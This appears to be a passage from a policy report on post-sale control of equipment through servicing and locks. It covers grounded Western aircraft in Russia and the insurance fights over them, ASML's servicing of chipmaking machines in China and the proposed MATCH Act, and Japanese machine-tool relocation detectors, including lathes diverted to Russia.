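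In August 2025, an Egyptian and a Philippine airline offered to take over up to seven of the grounded Airbuses, according to The Moscow Times' *Foreign Airlines Offer to Operate Grounded Airbus Jets for Russia* (2025). Russia's transport ministry and S7 rejected the offers the next month, according to the newspaper's *Russia Rejects Foreign Offers to Operate Grounded Airbus Passenger Planes* (2025). The aircraft might have been repaired abroad, but a lessor or a court might also have kept them there.

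Many long-haul aircraft have also been out of service. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that Aeroflot had 17 of its 59 wide-body aircraft in maintenance, some for over a year. Azur Air was flying 6 of its 11 long-haul aircraft and Nordwind only 2 of 9. Airlines worldwide operate far fewer wide-body aircraft than smaller single-aisle jets, so spare engines and parts for them are scarcer and cost more.

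By the autumn of 2026 Russia was looking abroad for extra capacity. It asked Vietnam to provide aircraft with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Any suitable aircraft would be an Airbus or a Boeing, so the Vietnamese airlines would risk American sanctions.

### Parts, repairs and safety

Russian airlines kept most of the fleet flying partly by taking parts from aircraft they could spare. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot had begun stripping some jets, including an almost new Airbus A350. The government had already advised airlines to do this to keep the rest of the foreign-built fleet flying at least until 2025. One aircraft can supply many useful parts, but an airline will eventually run out of aircraft to strip.

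Other parts came through intermediaries. Reuters later found customs records of at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reaching Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries that included the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and Kyrgyzstan. American prosecutors have caught some suppliers, including two men who ran a company in Kansas and pleaded guilty to sending aviation electronics to Russian customers through third countries. But a part can pass through several dealers, and BIS may not know who the final dealer is, even when it has jurisdiction over the first.

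Iran, which has kept Western aircraft flying under sanctions for decades, offered repairs. In April 2023 Aeroflot sent an A330 to Tehran for work by Mahan Air, which is also under an American denial order. United24 Media reports that Iranian workshops now repair landing gear for Russian aircraft but have made only limited progress with engines. Engines were also the hardest thing to replace at S7.

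The effect on safety is less clear than the effect on availability. In March 2026, after a special inspection, Russia's aviation regulator shortened Azur Air's operating certificate to expire on 8 June. The inspection began after a series of incidents with the airline's Boeing 757s and 767s, according to a report by the Russian news agency TASS relayed by Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site. The regulator rejected Azur's first corrective plan because it dealt with airworthiness too superficially. By early June, however, the head of the regulator said the restrictions might end that week.

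Azur's aircraft are old, and sanctions may have worsened existing maintenance problems without causing them. Still, the case shows that Russia's regulator was willing to restrict an airline publicly, although it had a strong interest in keeping the fleet in service.

Support can resume if politics change. In September 2025, the United States agreed to lift sanctions on the Belarusian airline Belavia when Belarus released 52 prisoners. Aviation Week's *Belavia Says U.S. Has Cleared It To Resume Boeing Parts Purchases* reports that the airline says it has American approval to buy Boeing parts and software directly again. The United States could use sanctions relief in bargaining because Belavia still needed American parts, even though it had found ways to operate without official supplies for three years.

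### Who paid for the missing aircraft

Unable to recover most of the aircraft, the lessors claimed on their insurance. Their policies generally combined "all risks" cover, for ordinary losses such as accidents and theft, with "war risks" cover, for events such as seizure or detention by a government. The two types of cover often had different insurers and limits, so each group of insurers had a reason to argue that the other should pay. Some insurers also argued that the aircraft were not lost because they might still be returned.

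The High Court in London gave its main judgment on 11 June 2025, after a trial of claims by six lessors over about 147 aircraft. Mr Justice Butcher decided that the lessors had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when the Russian export ban took effect, because by then it was more likely than not that they would never get them back. An act of the Russian government had caused the loss, so the war-risks insurers had to pay. AerCap had sought about $2 billion, mainly under its all-risks cover, and the court awarded it $1.035 billion under the lower war-risks limit.

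Insurers then went to court over who should bear the cost. Chubb had paid AerCap $57.6 million and Fidelis had paid it $240 million. They sued to recover about $340 million, but the High Court rejected their claims on 13 May 2026 (Corry, 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). They would instead have to use subrogation, pursuing the rights of the lessor they had paid. Another London trial concerns the insurance that the Russian airlines arranged. The reinsurers argue that Russian law prevents lessors from claiming directly under that insurance (Law360, *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*).

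Some lessors settled with the Russian side. In September 2023 AerCap received $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and 5 engines that it had leased to Aeroflot and its subsidiary Rossiya. Other lessors made similar deals, and Russia set aside about 300 billion roubles from its National Wealth Fund to finance the settlements. These compensated lessors for aircraft they were unlikely to recover and removed the risk to Russian airlines that the former owners would try to seize the aircraft at foreign airports.

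These settlements probably weakened the pressure on Russia to return the aircraft, although the American service ban could still apply. The settlements did not cover everything, and *Pourquoi la Russie refuse de rendre plus de 200 Airbus et Boeing* (Yehaiten, 2026) reported that Russia was still withholding more than 200 aircraft from their Western owners in November 2026.

### The Boeing 747 in Buenos Aires

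The United States had more success with the Boeing 747 cargo plane that it obtained from Argentina. Mahan Air had transferred the aircraft to Emtrasur, a Venezuelan state cargo airline, in 2021. The denial order against Mahan forbade the transfer without BIS's permission, which neither company had.

The 747 landed in Argentina on 6 June 2022 with a cargo of car parts. Fuel companies there refused to refuel it because they feared US penalties. The crew left for Uruguay to refuel, but Uruguay closed its airspace to them, so they had to return to Buenos Aires. Argentine authorities held the aircraft and investigated its 19 crew members, five of whom were Iranian. In July a US court issued a warrant to seize the plane, and the United States asked Argentina for help.

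The service ban worked in this case as BIS had hoped it would in Russia, because the suppliers had international business to protect and the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly somewhere it could get service. Aeroflot apparently had no trouble finding suppliers for its jets in Antalya and Phuket.

Argentina's government and courts were willing to detain the aircraft, which the United States could not have obtained through the denial of fuel alone. The breach of the denial order also gave American prosecutors a clear case for forfeiture. Venezuela demanded the aircraft's return but had little influence in Buenos Aires, especially after Javier Milei, a strong supporter of the United States, became president in December 2023. Argentina handed it over in February 2024, 20 months after it landed, and an American crew flew it to Florida. Venezuela called the transfer theft and closed its airspace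 to Argentine aircraft.

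## Chipmaking machines that depend on the manufacturer's service

A Russian airline that has lost Boeing's support can still buy used parts from dealers and send landing gear to Iran for repair. The owner of an advanced chipmaking machine has fewer alternatives, because only a few companies make such machines and their engineers often work full time in customers' plants. Since 2022 the United States has largely stopped American companies from servicing machines at China's most advanced chip plants. Dutch and Japanese companies still service their machines there, and in December 2026 Congress was considering a bill to make them stop.

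### What a lithography machine needs

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that the plant later cuts into chips. The plant coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material. The machine then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate, shrinks the image with lenses and projects it onto a small area of the wafer, repeating this until it has covered the wafer. Other machines etch material away or deposit new layers. An advanced chip needs dozens of printed layers, and each must line up with those below it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

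The Dutch company ASML dominates this market. Most of its machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The better DUV machines, called immersion machines, keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength, produced by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. No other company sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government does not let ASML supply them to China. Chinese plants instead make their most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, printing some layers in several passes.

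ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes maintenance as constant. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station staff at customers' plants to calibrate the machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. For example, the laser that supplies a DUV machine's light wears out, and an ASML engineer has to replace it. The machines also need software updates. A lithography machine that is a few nanometres out of alignment can ruin every wafer that passes through it, whereas a worn milling machine may still cut a usable part. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* points out that chip plants also run day and night, so they lose production whenever a machine stops.

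### The reported shut-off in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that ASML and its largest EUV customer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), could disable their most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two people told Bloomberg that American officials had privately warned the Dutch and Taiwanese governments of the danger. Two others said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion.

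Bloomberg did not name any of these people. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and three parts of the US government did not reply. Officials and executives who have spoken publicly have claimed less. In a 2022 CNN interview, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software diagnosis. That October, Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers that TSMC could not keep producing without foreign equipment such as ASML's. Both men described a withdrawal of support, which would take effect more slowly than a remote shut-off.

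Nobody has publicly explained how the shut-off would work. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), an article about Bloomberg's report, said the method was unclear but noted that the machines need regular servicing anyway. ASML might send a command over a network, or the machines might need regular approval from the company to keep running. If invading soldiers cut the plant's outside connections, they would block a shutdown command but eventually stop any machine that needed regular approval. It is also unclear whether the damage would be permanent, and whether the Dutch government could order ASML to act.

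Even if the report is right, it describes an unusually easy case. TSMC owns the machines and would presumably agree to disable them before an invader could use them, so ASML would not be acting against its customer. The report also covered only EUV machines. American officials are worried about DUV machines in China, whose owners want to keep them running, and there is no public evidence that ASML can switch those off.

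### The American engineers who left in 2022

In October 2022 the United States introduced broad controls on China's chip industry. One part, in force from 12 October, required "U.S. persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China (BIS, 2022). The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. Because the rule applies to people, it could stop an American engineer from repairing a Dutch machine even if the machine was outside American jurisdiction.

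Within days, the toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China* reported that support for equipment already installed at YMTC stopped and installation of new machines paused. S&P Global reported that KLA had ended service for advanced production lines in China and that Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million of sales in one quarter.

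ASML told its employees in the United States, including foreign nationals living there, to stop serving any customers in China while it worked out which plants the rule covered, according to TechCentral's *ASML tells US employees to stop working with customers in China* (2022) and eeNews Europe. Its Dutch and Chinese engineers could continue serving them.

BIS later narrowed the rule. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in listed allied countries, which include the Netherlands and Japan. An American who works for ASML can therefore service a Dutch machine at an advanced Chinese plant without breaking this rule. The rule still binds American companies, and BIS generally presumes it will refuse them a licence.

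### Dutch licences for spare parts

The Dutch government has controlled exports of ASML's more advanced immersion machines since 1 September 2023, as Klever (2024), then the trade minister, told parliament. In September 2024 the government added two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. ASML had previously needed American licences to ship those two, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

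The controls also affect machines that ASML had already delivered. AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* reported that the company needs a Dutch licence to send spare parts and software updates for any machine that has since come under the restrictions. A Chinese plant could have bought a 1980i when no Dutch licence was required and now need Dutch approval to get spare parts. Members of parliament had asked whether the government planned to stop renewing such licences, but the foreign ministry indicated that it planned no further limits on servicing.

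The Netherlands can therefore withdraw support from a particular plant by refusing an application, without new legislation, but it has mostly chosen not to. ChinaTalk says ASML and Tokyo Electron continue to service machines at Chinese plants known to make advanced chips.

ASML maintains that these decisions belong to governments. It told the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur in writing that a supplier cannot judge for itself whether a Chinese chipmaker should be under export controls, and described the machines it sends to China as old technology (ASML, 2025).

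### Annual permission for Korean and Taiwanese plants

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC also run large chip plants in China. The October 2022 controls would have cut off these plants, but the United States let suppliers keep serving them for a year without individual licences, as Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported. The United States later gave the companies standing authorisations as "validated end-users", a status that lets an approved plant receive listed American equipment and parts indefinitely.

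On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke this status, effective 31 December, for Samsung, SK Hynix and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC said a few days later that its Nanjing plant would lose its authorisation on the same date. BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing plants, but not to let them expand capacity or upgrade the technology. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

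That would have meant a lot of paperwork for plants that constantly need parts, and a late licence could have stopped a production line. In late December the United States instead gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences covering 2026, and TSMC announced on 1 January that it had received one for its Nanjing plant. The plants can continue much as before, but the companies must reapply each year.

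Nobody had accused the three companies of diverting anything. The revocation affected only future shipments, but a chip plant needs new shipments to keep its installed machines working. A similar decision would barely affect a factory that already has its milling machines. BIS gained a yearly opportunity to change the terms for equipment worth billions of dollars, and it did not interrupt production to get it.

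### The proposed ban on servicing

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act) would go much further. It would direct the administration to persuade allied governments to require licences for servicing chipmaking machines at certain Chinese plants, and to deny those licences. If the allies did not act within 150 days, the United States would have to impose the ban itself. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

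The bill defines servicing broadly, to include not only repair, calibration and software updates but also training, remote troubleshooting and maintenance advice. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands could therefore break the rules by talking a Chinese technician through a repair. The ban would cover advanced Chinese plants and any plant connected with named companies, including Huawei, YMTC and the chipmaker SMIC, even if the plant made only older kinds of chip. Existing plants owned by foreign companies, such as Samsung's, would be exempt.

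Congress would enforce this on foreign companies through their use of American technology. The April text would extend American jurisdiction to foreign equipment with any amount of controlled American content. ASML would find that hard to ignore, since its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California. According to ChinaTalk, the United States could fine or cut off from American technology any company that kept servicing the machines.

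The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, argues that allied companies have been filling the gap left by American toolmakers. The complaint is reasonable because the American restrictions cost Lam and Applied Materials business without necessarily keeping equipment out of Chinese plants.

The Netherlands objects mainly to Washington making the decision. The Dutch government told parliament that the bill could require companies to get a licence to maintain machines they had already delivered. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink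 MATCH Act*, 2026).

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. The research firm Morningstar estimated €5 billion to €7 billion (15 to 21 percent of ASML's 2025 sales), but thought the company could redirect most of that demand, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). ASML cannot replace the income from servicing a machine already in Shanghai as easily as it can find another buyer for a new one.

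The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* (2026). By early December its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. But the defence bill text released on 8 December included it.

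Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said this version was softer than the original but would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several important tools to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It is unclear from press reports how much of the servicing ban remains. If the April deadlines survive and the bill becomes law at the end of December, the allies would have until about the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension.

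They might still refuse. ChinaTalk gives the example of 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. China could also forbid ASML's Chinese subsidiary to comply, as it forbade compliance with American sanctions on refineries in May 2026.

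### How long the machines would keep running

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the affected machines would be inoperable within a year if the manufacturers stopped servicing them. It doubts that the plants would stop running, because most of the people who service these machines in China are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit them locally or hire them through subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, the plants could offer the same engineers higher pay to continue, although some specialised jobs still need people from abroad.

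Parts would be harder to replace. Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply the lasers for DUV machines, and a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes. Unauthorised dealers also sell copies of many components. A copied part may wear out sooner or reduce the number of working chips on each wafer, so a plant that kept its machines running could still lose output.

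Evidence on the effect of withdrawing service is mixed so far. In October 2018 the United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory-chip maker, and American engineers left its plant within days. Jinhua never reached the large-scale production it had planned. But it was still setting up its machines and also lost the help of its Taiwanese technology partner.

YMTC already had production lines running when its American engineers left in 2022, and one person told Bloomberg that it could probably keep some of them going with stockpiled components. Yet in early 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart a new YMTC memory chip and found about 270 layers of storage cells, more than twice the 128 layers at which the American restrictions began.

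YMTC had difficulties, and in 2023 its acting chairman, Chen Nanxiang, reportedly suggested that suppliers who could no longer provide parts for equipment should buy it back. This is a rare case of an owner proposing something close to a recall.

The YMTC case is better evidence about etching and deposition machines, which American companies had supplied, than about lithography. YMTC's memory chips gain capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which depends heavily on etching. ASML could also keep supporting Chinese customers from outside the United States, including SMIC, which surprised American officials in 2023 by making an advanced processor for a Huawei phone. No large plant seems to have run advanced lithography machines for years without their maker's help, and nobody has published figures on how often machines in Chinese plants break down. The one-year estimate is therefore largely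 untested.

### Whether a ban would speed up Chinese alternatives

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A plant manager who fears losing support for a foreign machine has a reason to buy a Chinese one, even if it is slower. The purchase gives the Chinese manufacturer money and, perhaps more usefully, a working production line on which to find and fix the machine's faults. The threat of a ban may be enough to prompt such purchases.

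Dassen has an obvious interest, since ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. China was trying to replace foreign lithography machines well before the bill. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine. That December, Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype, although it had not yet made working chips. The bill's supporters can reasonably answer that China will pursue these projects whether or not ASML keeps servicing its machines, and that this service helps Chinese plants make advanced chips in the meantime. The bill would also restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers, which could slow the development of replacements.

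The substitution argument is more convincing for etching and deposition than for lithography. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition machines to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though it doubts that manufacturers could quickly make enough of them. A servicing ban would probably push plants towards these machines, which they can already buy. Plants have far fewer alternatives in lithography, and losing ASML's support could set advanced production back for years.

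A complete ban would also give up some influence. While a plant still needs Dutch parts, the Dutch government can approve or refuse each application based on how the plant's operator behaves. Once the operator has learned to keep the machine running without ASML, or has scrapped it, an offer to resume service would have much less influence.

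## Machine tools that stop working when they are moved

Unlike a lithography machine, a lathe or a milling machine can run for decades with little help from its manufacturer. Some manufacturers, most of them Japanese, have therefore made their machines dependent on them by fitting a relocation detector, which locks the machine if anyone moves it and keeps it locked until the manufacturer supplies a code.

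Manufacturers have used these detectors since 2001. But in 2025, when Japanese officials traced about 30 lathes made by Tsugami to Russia, they reportedly had no way to disable the machines and could only order the company to stop supporting them.

### How a relocation detector works

Suppose a factory in Thailand buys a five-axis milling machine with a relocation detector and quietly sells it to a company abroad. When the movers lift the machine onto a lorry, the detector registers the movement. *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), shows owners a typical warning plate. According to the plate, the machine will not operate after a relocation or after vibration above a set limit.

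When one of these machines is moved, it will not cut until the new owner gets a code from the manufacturer. On machines from the Japanese company Mazak, the code changes with every move, so an old code will not work, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*.

Before issuing a code, the manufacturer checks where the machine is. *Export Control*, by the German-Japanese manufacturer DMG Mori, describes one of the stricter procedures. The company fits all its machines with a GPS device. Its export-control staff register the position of the approved site and the name of the employee who will go there. The employee takes a position reading at the site and unlocks the machine only if the reading matches the registered position. DMG Mori also follows this procedure for the first installation, so a machine diverted on its way to the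 buyer should arrive locked.

The American manufacturer Haas lets the owner do most of the work with a phone app. The owner photographs the front of the building, including a company name or address, then the machine and its serial number plate. Haas typically reviews the submission within one business day, and its export compliance team asks for more information if something looks wrong. This is quicker and cheaper than sending an engineer, but an engineer can look round the workshop and ask what is made there.

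The machine does not need a network connection, because someone can type the code in by hand. The manufacturer disables a machine by withholding the code, which works only after the machine has been moved. Unlike the expiring permits that some researchers have proposed for AI chips, a code stays valid until the next move. If the Thai factory starts making missile parts without moving its milling machine, the detector will not trigger and the manufacturer cannot stop the machine.

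### From Citizen to DMG Mori

The Japanese lathe maker Citizen introduced relocation detectors in 2001 on machines for other Asian countries and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007, according to Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs*. Mazak began putting them on every new machine, including those for American customers, around the start of 2008. The trade magazine American Machinist called Mazak's move the first use of the technology to prevent export violations, though its editor, Vernyi, later pointed out that Citizen had done so earlier.

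A motion sensor shows that a machine has moved, but not where. A manufacturer that gives out codes by telephone has to take the owner's word for the new address, unless it sends someone to look. Satellite positioning gives the manufacturer a location to compare with the owner's account. The company now called DMG Mori was using both methods by 2014, when an owner's complaint described a GPS and gyroscope package in a Mori Seiki milling machine.

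### What Japan's trade ministry requires

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses exports of precise machine tools, has mostly rewarded manufacturers for fitting detectors rather than requiring them to. Its main safeguard, which predates the detectors, is a signed pledge from the buyer to use the machine only for civil purposes and to get the exporter's written consent before reselling, moving or re-exporting it.

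JMTBA (2024) tells owners that the pledge is a commitment to METI and lasts until they sell or scrap the machine. An owner who breaks it may also lose service on machines not involved in the breach. For a factory with 20 machines from the same manufacturer, that could be a bigger threat than having one lathe locked.

METI's *厳正な輸出管理の実施について* (2007), a notice on strict export control, welcomed the first detectors as a sign that some manufacturers were taking the problem seriously, but it did not tell the others to do the same.

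As an incentive, METI decided in November 2009 that the owner of a machine tool with a detector no longer had to promise to get consent before moving it within the same country, as long as nobody else became its owner or user. In October 2010, METI extended this exemption to the other equipment in the same entry of its control list, on the terms set out in *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010).

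In return, the manufacturer had to guarantee that the detector would lock the machine if it left the floor where it was first installed, even for another floor of the same building. The manufacturer also had to control the codes and get the exporter's consent whenever the owner asked for one. The exporter promised to check whether the user had broken a related part of the pledge. In effect, METI let the check take place after the move, provided the machine could not run in the meantime.

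METI went further on stock sales, in which a foreign dealer buys a machine before finding a customer for it. Officials reviewing such a sale have no final user to examine. From 17 March 2014 METI allowed stock sales of controlled machine tools to a group of countries only if the machines had detectors. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a petition from a Japanese export-control association, shows that the rule allowed manufacturers to begin making stock sales to China and India but also required them to fit detectors for Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan and other places where METI had previously allowed such sales without them.

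METI's reason was that machines from dealers' stock were repeatedly involved in breaches of the pledge. CISTEC asked METI to punish the dealers responsible and exempt seven countries and territories that had no part in developing nuclear weapons. Manufacturers had told CISTEC that a detector would make their small lathes too expensive to compete. Companies without a local service network would also have to send staff from Japan, because only certain people could enter the passwords.

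Manufacturers were still asking for more credit in JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), which argued that METI should not count an unauthorised move as a breach if the detector had locked the machine. They offered to send photographs of the machine, its control panel and its serial number as proof. The request makes sense if the only concern is what the machine can make at the time. But METI also had a reason to keep recording such moves, since an owner who ships a machine without permission may do it again with one that has no detector.

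The latest incentive dates from May 2025. Under METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), machine tools with detectors can be exported to certain countries under a type of bulk licence, so the exporter does not have to apply for each shipment.

The same reforms tightened the rules for exporting second-hand machines from Japan. If a reseller wants to use its own measurements to show that a machine less than 20 years old is too imprecise to need a licence, it must now check those measurements with the manufacturer and notify METI.

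### Why manufacturers accepted the detectors

In June 2007 Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of precision measuring devices, was punished for export violations with a fine of about $350,000 and a three-year ban on exporting certain products, and four former executives received prison sentences. Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* cites the case to explain why Mazak acted a few months later. A manufacturer could screen its own customers but had little control over resale. Vernyi gives the hypothetical example of a dealer who offers an honest factory owner 25 percent above the going price for a machine, with no questions asked, on behalf of a client in Iran.

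Mazak's president, Tomohisa Yamazaki, decided to fit the detectors to all the company's machines. Brian Papke, who ran the American business, accepted that Mazak might lose some customers who thought a lock would reduce a machine's resale value.

Manufacturers may also use these locks to avoid warranty claims. A technician who had repaired such machines for 20 years commented on Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014) that the machines need full recalibration after a move. Without it, a machine can crash into itself, and the customer may then claim the repair under warranty. A lock makes the customer call the manufacturer first. This is one technician's opinion, but it would help explain why companies fit detectors to machines that are staying in countries they trust.

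### What customers objected to

Boing Boing took up a complaint from the owner of a Mori Seiki mill who had bought the machine outright but still needed the manufacturer's permission to use it after moving it. Permission could reportedly take a month. A workshop that earns $100 an hour from a machine running eight hours a day would lose about $16,000 over 20 working days, compared with $800 during a one-day review like the one Haas describes. In the original discussion, a representative of the manufacturer offered to fix the problem at once. A commenter there blamed the month's wait on a poor service company, though the owner would lose the same income whichever company caused the delay.

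Some machines can lock even when they are only moved across the workshop. Vernyi thought this would be "no big deal" with Mazak's detectors, because the owner only had to ask for a code. METI's 2010 terms covered only moves off the original floor, so they did not require a lock for such a short move. A manufacturer may set its sensor to react to shorter moves, perhaps because it is hard to build one that ignores a ten-metre move but reliably detects a move downstairs. For planned work, Haas offers a code that turns the sensor off for five days.

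An earthquake could presumably also lock a machine, if the detector reacts to strong vibration. A large earthquake might stop hundreds of machines in the same district just as roads close and engineers have other emergencies. A satellite reading would show the manufacturer that a machine had not moved, but the manufacturer would still have to issue a code for each one. JMTBA asks owners who need to evacuate a machine after a disaster to consult the supplier, or the manufacturer if they cannot reach the supplier.

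That advice is less helpful if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, because the owner might have an undamaged machine that nobody can unlock. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by arranging for a trade association or a ministry to issue codes if it closed, but more people could then unlock its machines. Manufacturers have worried more about their customers going bankrupt, because a liquidator may sell the machines to whoever pays most. DMG Mori gives this as one of its reasons for fitting the device.

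Boing Boing also reported that manufacturers were using the locks to help repossess machines from customers who had missed lease payments. A commenter who was hoping to buy such a mill disputed this, saying they had seen no evidence for it and that banks usually provide the finance. The lock would also be poorly suited to repossession, because a customer who stops paying can keep using the machine as long as it isn't moved.

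### The missing Tsugami lathes

Japan banned exports of controlled machine tools to Russia from 5 March 2022, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Tighter export control regulations based on the situation in Ukraine* (2022). Russian factories kept getting Japanese machines through China. Customs records reviewed for The Insider's *Yen don't stink* show that imports of Tsugami machines and parts rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024. Only 4 of the 206 shipments in 2024 contained used equipment.

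Early in 2025 Ukraine warned Japan that Russian forces were using Japanese machine tools, and METI began an investigation. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, announced the results on 14 August. Prots reports in *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* that METI had found that more than 300 Tsugami machines sold to seven Chinese companies were missing, and had traced about 30 of them to Russia. Vlasiuk expected the others to "surface in the same place".

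According to Vlasiuk, Japan ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the intermediaries and to stop supporting the machines already in Russia, because nobody could disable them remotely. Vlasiuk had an interest in showing that Ukraine's warnings were getting results. METI was less specific when it replied to The Insider around the same time. It acknowledged that Japanese machine tools were reaching Russia through third countries and said it gave Tsugami and other companies information to help them control their exports.

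Vlasiuk did not explain why remote disablement was impossible. The lathes may have had no relocation detectors. If they did, someone may already have entered valid codes, and Tsugami would have had no chance to refuse a code until someone moved the lathes again.

Many of the lathes may also have come from Tsugami's factory in China. METI attached its detector terms to licences for exports from Japan, so a lathe that Tsugami made in China and sold to a Chinese dealer might never have needed such a licence. METI told The Insider it knew that Tsugami manufactured there. DMG Mori goes further than the law requires by applying its Japanese export procedures to machines it makes in China, India, Europe and the United States.

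Journalists working with the Ukrainian research group StateWatch tested the Chinese route for the group's *“Lost” Machines* (12 September 2025) by posing as managers of a Russian company that made radar parts. A Chinese dealer first told them that Tsugami equipment could not go to Russia, but later offered them any lathe from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary without asking about the buyer.

The real number of diverted machines is probably well above 300. The $62 million for 2024 includes parts, but at an assumed $200,000 per lathe it would pay for about 310 machines in that year alone. One Chinese company, Ele Technology, registered in April 2022, less than two months after the invasion, and shipped $49 million of the equipment before the United States sanctioned it in October 2024.

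Tsugami would have struggled to notice 300 missing lathes from its sales figures. More than 100,000 of its machines are in China, about half of all it has delivered, so 300 is roughly 0.3 percent of them. A lock that stayed on until someone had visited the first site would have revealed far more, because the code for each missing lathe would have been requested from an unexpected place or not at all.

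Ending support will probably take effect slowly. Most of the lathes were new in 2023 or 2024, and a factory can often get replacement parts from dealers or strip them from a spare machine, as Russian airlines have done with aircraft. Ending the contracts may matter more because it makes further purchases harder. But StateWatch found that most of the Chinese suppliers started business only after 2022, so a new company can replace one that Tsugami has dropped.

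### Detectors on machines in Russia

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many diverted machines a detector has kept from working, in Russia or anywhere else. The manufacturers' 2021 petition suggests that detectors do lock some machines after unauthorised moves, since manufacturers would have had little reason to ask METI to excuse cases that never arose. They also acknowledged in the petition that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches of buyers' pledges. Detectors had evidently not deterred every owner from moving a machine without permission, although they may have revealed more of those moves.

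A relocation detector would not have been triggered in many Russian weapons plants. About 30 Russian defence companies bought DMG Mori machines before the full-scale invasion, according to Militarnyi's *German-Japanese machine tool manufacturer supplied weapons production equipment to Russia*. If a machine stays where the manufacturer installed it, the detector will not disable it, even if the owner's work changes. DMG Mori (2024) has disputed allegations against it.

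Other machines are too old to have relocation detectors. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* shows Ele Technology offering a Tsugami lathe made in 2001, the year Citizen fitted its first detectors. The tools that McDonnell Douglas sold to China in 1994 were older still. An owner with enough time and skill may also be able to defeat a lock on a machine in its own workshop.

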